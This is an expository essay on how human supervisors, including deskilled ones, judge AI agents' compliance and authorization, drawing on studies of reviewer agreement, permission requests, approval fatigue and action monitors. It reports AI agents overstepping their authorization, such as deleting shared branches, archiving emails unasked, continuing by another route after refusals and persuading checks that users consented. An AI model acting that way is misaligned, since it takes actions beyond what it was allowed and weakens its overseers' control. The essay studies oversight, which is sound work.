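Finding the rule gets harder as policies grow. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, estimate that more than 2,000 distinct rules applied to MyCity, a chatbot run by New York City. A supervisor who overlooks a rule gets no warning. If the policy also requires an asbestos survey before any roof work, she won't learn that from the roofer's bill. Knowing the firm's policies helps her find such rules more than knowing how to keep its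 books.

### Agreement and chance

Few policy questions have a known correct answer, so researchers often have two people judge the same items separately and count how often they agree. The raw count can be misleading. Suppose the former accountant and a purchasing manager check the same 100 invoices and each flag 10, five of them the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 invoices, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

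Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two people agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had flagged as many items as they actually did, but at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial".

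Two reviewers can agree closely and both be wrong. If the firm has lowered its limit from 10,000 euros to 5,000 and both reviewers remember the old limit, they can reach a kappa of 1 while missing the same violations.

### Lists and opinions in hospital records

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether explicit rules help less skilled reviewers, because their staff judge past care from patients' records in two ways. In explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against a list of criteria. In implicit review, the reviewer gives an overall opinion of the care, which takes the kind of knowledge needed to apply the reasonable-price rule.

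Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, had three groups use both review methods on 684 records from nine English hospitals. The groups were 16 doctors, 13 nurses and other clinically trained staff, and nine audit staff with no clinical training. Agreement on overall opinions, measured by intraclass correlation (similar to kappa, but for scores on a scale), was 0.46 to 0.52 between reviewers in the same group and 0.24 to 0.43 between reviewers in different groups. The groups may have agreed less with each other because they focused on different things. In their written comments, the audit staff mostly reported facts from the record, the nurses wrote mainly about the process of care, and the doctors concentrated on its technical side.

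With the list of criteria, agreement within each group rose to between 0.61 for the audit staff and 0.88 for the doctors. The list helped people without clinical training, but they still agreed with one another less than the doctors did. These figures measure agreement only within each group, so the audit staff could have agreed with one another and still read the records differently from the doctors.

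*Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research* (Mi, Collins and colleagues, 2013) compared lay reviewers directly with an expert. A surgeon taught two research coordinators, who had no clinical training, to extract facts from the notes on knee replacements. All three then reviewed the same 75 patients' records. The task matches the classifying step of a compliance check, but the reviewers did not then apply a rule to what they found.

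| Fact to extract | Kappa with the surgeon, coordinator with two years in orthopedic research | Kappa with the surgeon, coordinator with one year |
|---|---|---|
| Which knee | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether the operation included releasing a certain ligament | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Whether the leg was bowed, knock-kneed or straight | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Which part of the knee was most diseased | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Agreement fell as the items called for more interpretation. But the less experienced coordinator's disagreements with the surgeon about the shape of the leg were mostly harmless. The published totals imply that there were 21, and that in at least 18 the coordinator recorded that there was too little information to tell, while the surgeon gave an answer. A firm can refer a case marked this way to someone who can tell, but it can't do that with a confident mistake.

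When violations are rare, a high agreement rate doesn't show that a supervisor can detect them. In the study, one coordinator recorded that the surgeons had used cement in every operation, and the expert recorded it in all but one. They agreed 98.6% of the time, but kappa was 0 because someone who wrote "cement" every time without opening any records would have agreed with the expert just as often. A supervisor who approves every invoice would also get a kappa of 0.

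The lay reviewers in both studies received training. Mi's study had only two coordinators, who practised until the surgeon judged their reviews accurate and used a form that listed key words to look for. The results suggest that trained people without domain skill can apply explicit criteria fairly well, but least well where the facts need interpreting. A deskilled accountant starts with more background than these reviewers had, though some of what she remembers about the policy may be out of date.

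Expertise can even interfere with a strict check. Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared nurses who applied explicit criteria with physicians who gave their own opinions on the records of 1,025 older patients. Their agreement on whether there was a problem with the quality of care was no better than chance for surgical patients (kappa 0.00) and only slightly better for medical patients (kappa 0.13). Where they differed, the physicians said that the problem was unavoidable, too small to matter or without bad consequences. The two groups differed in both profession and method, so the comparison can't separate the effects. But the physicians' reasons mostly concern whether a lapse mattered, not whether it happened. Similarly, a practising accountant who knows that a particular roofer is always the cheapest might excuse a missing second quote that someone who knows less would report.

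### Vague terms

Experts, too, struggle to apply vague standards. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, a 1996 study of New York hospitals, pairs of physicians reviewed 7,533 cases and judged whether medical care had injured the patient. They disagreed extremely in 12.9% of cases, more than the 10% in which both found an injury. They agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat, so omissions were again the hardest to judge.

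Judgments seem to be more reliable when there is good evidence about what to do. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, found that a single physician's overall opinion had a reliability of 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where research had established fairly well what good care is. For chronic lung disease and a group of acute illnesses, where there was less evidence, it was between 0.16 and 0.26. If practising physicians are no more reliable than that, restoring a supervisor's lost skill would not make their judgments under a vague rule reliable.

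Legal experts had a similar difficulty in *AIReg-Bench* (2025). Three of them read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was to comply with an article of the European Union's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Much of the disagreement came from one harsh rater and one lenient rater, and excluding them raised alpha to 0.786. A firm can reduce such disagreement by having its supervisors judge the same few cases and discuss their differences, since people can be too strict or too lenient even when they understand the facts.

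The experts who write social media companies' content policies do much of the classifying in advance, by removing as much vagueness as they can before a reviewer sees a post. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on automated content labelling, companies write the policies for their frontline reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave little room for personal judgment, and often include instructions on when to escalate a case.

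Deskilled supervisors can't reliably judge every case of whether a written policy was followed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky using shared guidelines. They agreed on every safe post but disagreed 163 times on the moderated ones, mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats. A firm that tests its supervisors only on clear cases could see perfect agreement without learning how they judge the cases that need a supervisor.

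The firm could treat its reasonable-price rule the same way by asking someone who knows roofing to list maximum prices per square metre. The former accountant could then apply the rule by measuring and multiplying. The rule would be clearer but would fit individual jobs less well. She would reject a fair bill for an unusually steep roof and approve an inflated bill for an easy one if it fell just under the maximum. The list would also go out of date, and she might be slow to notice.

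### Rules that conflict or miss the case

Rules that are clear individually can still be hard to apply together. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI content moderation, distinguishes rules that decide whether another rule applies, rules that shift another rule's threshold, and rules that override another rule. A purchasing policy can have all three. The two-quote rule might apply only to outside suppliers, with a threshold of 10,000 euros for those the firm has already vetted and an exception for emergencies. If the warehouse ceiling is leaking, the supervisor has to know about the exception and decide whether the leak is an emergency.

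People find it easier to recognize a rule than to say whom it covers. In *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), pairs of people turned policy documents into separate rules that a computer could test. Their agreement on whether a passage contained a rule was 0.83 (kappa), but their agreement on whom the rule covered was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha). A supervisor might therefore find an emergency exception in a policy and still be unsure whether it applies to warehouses.

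If two rules conflict and the policy doesn't say which prevails, there may not yet be a correct answer. The annotators of *RuleSafe-VL* could mark a case as underdetermined, and a supervisor needs the same option, along with someone to ask. Without the option, she has to invent an answer, and the firm's records will show it as an ordinary compliance check. The person who settles the conflict might be a compliance officer, who in the framework by Gaube and colleagues can work in a separate layer from the person who watches individual outputs.

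A case that the rule's author did not foresee is more troublesome because the rule may seem to fit it. Suppose the agent gets its second quote from a website that prices any roof from a satellite picture. There are now two quotes on file, but the rule's author assumed that a quote came from a roofer who had looked at the roof and wanted the job, and wrote neither condition down. The supervisor has to know what the rule is for in order to object. Someone who has bought building work will probably see the problem at once, but someone who has only counted quotes may not.

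### Good marks for mediocre work

Work can follow every rule on a list and still be poor. For example, a firm would satisfy most of the roofing policy if it got two overpriced quotes and accepted the lower one.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much people can miss when they judge work against a list of criteria. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, by varying its instructions on depth, precision and similar traits. Then 51 lawyers with at least three years' experience judged the results. On some tasks they scored each piece against a list of criteria written by legal experts, and on others they picked the better of two pieces shown side by side.

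| Measure | Scoring by criteria | Comparing two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order of quality (1 is perfect) | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Better piece came out ahead (50% is chance) | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

When two pieces were compared on a single criterion, the better and the worse piece got the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The lawyers could evidently see a difference that the lists mostly did not record.

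Part of that difference was due to length. The better pieces were usually longer, and a follow-up test suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in comparing pieces was associated with length. Longer legal work may be better because it deals with more complications, or the lawyers may have preferred length itself, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also defined quality through their own instructions to the model, and the lists were not written to detect quality in that sense. Still, a high score on a list is weak evidence that a contract is good.

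The checklist itself may be flawed. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language models chose between pairs of AI answers. They were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but struggled with poor criteria written by a model. A supervisor who gets her checklist from the agent she supervises would probably have similar trouble.

### What a computer leaves for the supervisor

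Under a written policy, a deskilled supervisor most reliably makes the judgments that a computer can also make. So, by Bainbridge's argument about fully specified rules, a human check of the two-quote rule may be reliable but add little.

Speed alone is a strong reason to hand the routine checks to a model. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers against a sample solution, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The small language model that Pitis and colleagues trained can check a text of a few thousand words against 1,000 criteria in under two seconds, and it gives a separate verdict on each criterion.

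Accuracy is less clear-cut when a rule depends on reading a situation. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested people and AI models on whether images violated a policy that changed from case to case, so that a picture allowed in medical education might be forbidden on a family site. People averaged 89% accuracy and the best model 78%. However, the researchers produced the answer key by having AI models describe each image and a program apply the rules to the descriptions, so some of the people's apparent errors may have been errors in the key. Newer models may also have closed the gap. The design does show that a program can apply the rules without error once a person or model has classified the facts.

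A person still has to confirm that the computer's rules match the policy, much as someone has to read the formal statement of a theorem after a proof checker has accepted the proof. Pitis and colleagues assume that somebody has already translated the policy into specific yes-or-no questions, and point out that their model checks only those questions. They leave a general way of validating the translation to future work. Their model also uses "not applicable" both when a rule is irrelevant to the case and when it applies but the record contains too little to decide it. A firm should separate these two situations and have a person look at cases of the second kind.

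A supervisor can start by reading the translated rules, but a clear rule can still be wrong for the firm. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers rated machine-written rules and generally agreed more on whether a rule was clear than on whether their own organisation could use it. The supervisor can learn more by trying the rules on test cases. For example, they could test sample invoices on a program that stops any invoice above 5,000 euros unless it finds two documents labelled "quote".

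| Test case | What the policy's author intended | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| One bill for 18,000 euros, one quote | Stop it | Stops it |
| The same job as four bills for 4,500 euros each, one quote | Stop them | Pays all four |
| Two quotes from companies with the same owner | Stop it | Pays it |
| An emergency repair that the policy exempts, one quote | Pay it | Stops it |

The supervisor can check this without reading the program. She writes down what should happen in each case, runs the program and looks for differences. When she is unsure what the policy's author intended, she can ask. The hard part is thinking of the cases. A person who has never handled purchases might try only the top row, find that the program works and approve it. The former accountant has probably seen a supplier split a bill to stay under a limit, and she can remember that trick without knowing the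 current tax rules. She should repeat the tests whenever the policy or the program changes, and add a case each time an invoice gets through that should not have.

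## Deciding whether an action was authorized

To decide whether the agent was allowed to pay the deposit for the second building, the supervisor needs the finance manager's instruction to the agent, because she can't tell from the purchasing policy. She doesn't need to know how to book a deposit or what a roof should cost.

Of the four judgments, this one seems to need the least domain skill, because people set the standard and the supervisor can ask them what they meant. She either gave the agent its task or knows who did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who has forgotten how to do the work may still know what she wanted done. But the agent made the other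 30% of the decisions about what to do, and the supervisor can't judge whether those were authorized just by remembering what she asked for.

Some limits require domain skill to check. If the manager authorized the agent to pay only for repairs, the former accountant has to decide whether the roof job was a repair, and can't do that reliably. A firm can often avoid this problem by stating limits as amounts, suppliers, recipients and dates, which anyone can check.

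### What the judgment needs instead

The supervisor has to remember what the user asked for, including the limits of the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a program. The agent started deleting versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both actions served the user's goal, so a supervisor who remembered the goal but not the exact words of the request would probably find them reasonable.

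Even when the user's words are available, it can be hard to tell which actions they authorize. Anthropic built an automatic check in which a language model judges an agent's riskier actions before they run. When tested on 52 real actions that had gone too far, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

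A supervisor also needs a description of what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information. These requests typically show a command but not its effect on the files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. An office agent might ask to "run the month-end payment batch". The supervisor knows that the firm wanted a batch, but not which payments are in this one. If the request listed them, she could judge the batch without knowing how to investigate it.

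Finally, she has to pay attention, and the evidence suggests that this is the hardest of the three.

### A day with an overeager assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well lay people judge whether an action was authorized. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a scripted day as it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were required by the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants read a plain description of each action with the amount, recipient or data involved.

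Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after a language model had allowed the other eight.
- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

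| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's standing rules, then the person | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. In the original randomized sample of 94, the gap between standing rules and deciding every time was 25 points.

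The rules gave weak protection mainly because 114 of the 140 (81%) were "ask" rules, which sent the decision back to the person during the day. People approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that their "ask" rules referred to them. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules blocked 31. In a questionnaire before the task, participants had answered "never" about 56 of the actions that later came to them under an "ask" rule, but they approved 24 of these.

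When the assistant asked permission to overreach, people with standing rules approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided on everything. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those requests, so the strictest people are missing from the 67%. Perhaps writing rules also made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence that she is in control.

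People who decided every time blocked 59.6% of the overreach and denied about 6% of the required actions. That gives a sensitivity index of about 1.8, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. Someone with the same index who was equally likely to make either kind of mistake would block about 82% of the overreach but also deny 18% of the required actions. Much of the overreach therefore got through because people were inclined to approve actions, and less of it because they couldn't tell it from required actions.

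### Unrequested but welcome

The average hides large differences between the seven actions. The percentages below are the shares of requests that people approved.

| Unrequested action | Person decided every time | Model reviewed first | Person's own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
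| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, people who decided every time blocked about 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. Whether approving the call was a mistake depends on what authorization is for.

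Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent can do wrong even when nothing bad happens. In their example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It makes the suggestions but also archives and deletes some messages. She loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself, and she has less reason to trust it with her inbox. Across 24 tested combinations of model, settings and software, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so about as often when the action caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), so a supervisor who looks only for damage will miss many cases.

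But Emily's agent acted without asking, while Yan's assistant asked most participants first. If a person knowingly approves a phone call, the call is authorized even if the original request didn't cover it. The approval is a mistake only if the person wrongly believes the original request included the call, or approves it without thinking. Yan's data don't show which of these happened. The low approval rate for the public post suggests that many people did consider the consequences. It is harder to believe that the third who approved permanently deleting a timesheet wanted it deleted.

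An employee also has to consider whether she has the authority to give permission. Yan's participants decided about their own money and messages in the simulation, so they could permit whatever they liked, but the former accountant is looking after the firm's money. She can probably let the agent phone the roofer to confirm his bank details, but she should ask the finance manager before letting it pay the deposit for the second building, however sensible the payment looks.

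The supervisor has to ask whether anyone requested the action and, if not, whether she has the authority to add it. Recording the two answers separately helps, because someone who later sees that she approved one extra action may otherwise assume that similar ones are part of the task. Anthropic's automatic check sometimes made this mistake, treating approval of an earlier action as consent to a similar one.

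### Rules that settle too little or too much

A standing rule saves a supervisor from making the same decision repeatedly, but it has to fit cases that she hasn't seen. Yan's categories were so broad that "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "spend money automatically" would have allowed the lounge pass. But this breadth doesn't fully explain why people chose "ask". Every action that involved private information was overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked any legitimate action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category. They didn't know in advance which actions would come up, so it was reasonable to keep their options open.

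Software developers tend to make the opposite mistake of authorizing too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered everything written in a particular programming language, so they permitted almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that began with "python".

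Narrower rules would avoid both problems. Yan suggests basing them on details such as the recipient, amount or purpose. At the invoice firm, the agent could pay automatically when the supplier, amount and bank account all match an approved purchase order, never pay into an account that nobody has verified, and ask about any other payment. Software can enforce such a rule, and the finance manager can read it in a minute.

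Yan also proposes that the system look for patterns in past approvals and suggest rules for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, for example, it could offer to allow those messages automatically. Confirmation is essential because a long run of approvals may only mean that the person has stopped reading the requests.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied it among people who build software, interviewing 18 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions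 at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

Many of them still seem to use the right standard when they do look. In the survey, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 77% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining wider powers. People may overstate how careful they are in such self-reports.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were sound.

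Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

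Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Still, professional testers should know more about dangerous commands than most supervisors, and they did not stop to read the requests. Restoring a deskilled supervisor's knowledge would therefore probably not solve this problem.

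People are more critical when they review a whole plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, not because the agent had exceeded its task. But users see a plan before the work begins, while they still remember the request, and it shows how the steps fit together. The former accountant might judge one proposed payment run more carefully than forty separate payments. She would still need a check that the agent kept to the plan.

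Supervisors also change their methods as they get used to an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for a program, where the user can restore the previous version, but it works badly for a bank transfer because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

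Firms can save people's attention for such irreversible actions by having another AI system review the routine ones. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of the seven cases, so a person had to deal with only three. But the person never sees an action that the reviewer approved by mistake.

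A firm that discourages agents from asking questions, to spare its supervisors, could also end up with agents that exceed their authorization more often. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since agents may consult more often on some tasks than on others.

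### Allowed steps with a forbidden result

Full attention to each request is not always enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent then takes three steps:

1. It reads the invoices, as it must to reconcile them.
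2. It copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which stays inside the firm for now.
3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

A user wants to withhold detailed rows of data from an auditor, but the agent puts them in a file and asks to send it to him. A supervisor who sees only the request to send the file has no reason to object, because the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Yet her approval would send the auditor the rows, which Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative authorization failure. To notice the problem, she has to connect the request with what went into the file and with the limit the user set at the start.

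One experiment measured how the design of an approval request affects people's judgments of whether an action was authorized. Eighty volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each of four displays, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's limits, some on their own and others only in combination with earlier steps. The sensitivity index in the table is calculated from the two approval rates.

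| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Sensitivity index | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's limits and a log of every step, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
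| The same facts as with the log, organized around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with more evidence became somewhat more reluctant to approve anything, but the rising index shows that they also got better at telling forbidden requests from legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from having the facts, and it is uncertain whether organizing them helped further. After adjustment, reviewers with the organized display approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than reviewers with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

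The organized display didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these forbidden requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. The experiment probably also makes every display look more effective than it would be in practice, because half the requests were forbidden, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert. In an office where one request in a thousand is forbidden, the same reviewers might stop reading the combined effect by the second week.

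Yan's participants and these volunteers were lay people, not experts who had lost a skill. They still represent a deskilled supervisor better when judging authorization than they would when checking correctness, because the tasks required them to understand the user's instructions, not to have professional training. A former accountant should follow a plainly worded request at least as well as they did. But they supervised an agent for less than half an hour and had nothing at stake, while she may have spent months approving sound payments, with her job depending on the result. Nobody has measured how well people in her position judge authorization.

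### An approval request that she can judge

The organized display follows four principles that a firm can use for any approval request. Suppose the finance manager told the agent to pay the roofer no more than 18,000 euros for the warehouse. The agent paid him a deposit of 6,000 euros in March. His bill for 18,000 euros now arrives and matches the purchase order. A plain request would read "Pay 18,000 euros to the roofing contractor?", and the supervisor would probably agree. A better request has four parts:

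1. **Restate the limit.** Quote the manager's instruction word for word, so that the supervisor doesn't have to rely on her memory of it.
2. **Show the exact action.** Give the payee, account number, amount and date from the payment system. If any of these changes after she approves, the agent has to ask again.
3. **State the combined effect.** "With the deposit paid in March, this payment would bring the total to 24,000 euros."
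4. **Link the evidence.** Let her open the bank record of the deposit, the bill and the purchase order. If a record is missing, say so.

She can now compare 24,000 with 18,000, which requires no accounting skill. Her old skill may still help her see what went wrong, because she knows that a final bill should deduct the deposit. A supervisor without that knowledge could stop the payment just as well and leave the explanation to someone else.

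The combined effect is the hardest part to produce, because it requires finding the earlier steps that matter. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a monitor records what the agent actually does. When the agent reads several files and writes a new one, the monitor treats everything the agent read as a possible source of the new file. If the agent read invoice data before writing report.csv, the monitor can warn that report.csv may contain invoice rows, regardless of the file's name.

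In a test with 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, and 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. If its records are incomplete, it reports the result as unknown rather than safe. But when it misses a violation altogether, the supervisor receives a reassuring summary and has little reason to look further. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

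The agent's own account is a poor source for any of the four parts. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic check because an agent can argue persuasively that the user has already agreed to something. The check became worse at catching overreach when it could also see these explanations and the output of the agent's tools, and a tired supervisor may be just as easy to persuade.

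If she refuses, she should make clear what her refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had denied several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route stayed within the limit the refusals were meant to set. In the roofing case, "Don't make this payment" would leave the agent free to try two transfers of 9,000 euros, while "Pay him no more than another 12,000 euros in total" would rule that out.

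## Noticing what the agent did not know

A good approval request shows the supervisor her instructions, the payment and every earlier step, but it can't show her a fact that never reached the agent. For example, in the unrecorded call, the site manager withheld the roofer's payment over the leak, so paying the bill would be a mistake even if it passed the other three checks.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even if the formula is accurate for professors in general, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Meehl also argued that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, so he meant the broken leg as an exception. It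 is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps the professor at home. Most facts that a formula leaves out are weaker evidence. Someone who overrules the formula because the professor looked tired at lunch will probably make the prediction worse.

To catch a broken leg, a supervisor has to know the fact, which depends on contact with people and places, and see that it matters, which may depend on domain skill. Anyone who hears about the leak will understand why the firm shouldn't pay yet. But suppose the site manager also mentions that an insurer is covering half the cost of the roof, because a storm damaged the old one. Most people would just take this as good news. An accountant would realize that the firm has to record the insurer's payment, and that the storm may affect whether the job counts as a repair.

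The field studies below test whether people improve on a machine's output by using facts the machine lacks. The machines were scoring tools and forecasting software, which are much narrower than an agent, and the people still did the work themselves. The studies can therefore show how well practising workers use outside facts, but not how much of that ability a deskilled supervisor keeps.

### Call screeners with a faulty score

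Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls the agency should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the tool.

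The screeners made up for many errors before anyone had discovered them. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with an understated score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The home visits suggest they chose well. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been understated, and after 15% of the others in that range.

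The screeners were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and clearly did so only at the top of the scale. For the highest-risk cases, the tool displayed a label that made investigation mandatory unless a superior agreed to skip it. The screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

These screeners had access to the missing facts because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A former accountant has the same advantage, at least at first, but her successor does not.

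### Buyers who talk to their suppliers

A car parts retailer gave its buyers a tool that recommended which slow-selling products to remove from each store. The buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial, with more than 30,000 products, that tested whether the buyers had information the tool lacked. The company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

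The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) attributes the difference to what the buyers heard from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which parts are failing before an independent retailer has sold any. The tool had no sales history for these products, but a buyer could ask a friend at the manufacturer. Most of the products were older, though, and the tool already had good data on them, so the buyers lost money when they overruled it on those.

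In a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts, merchants could instead change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide what to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The web appendix shows that the gains were again concentrated, with about 97% of the net gain coming from the fifth of products that had earned the most in the previous year. For some low earners, the merchants' changes reduced profit. The changes also cut the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60% for new products, but made almost no difference for established ones.

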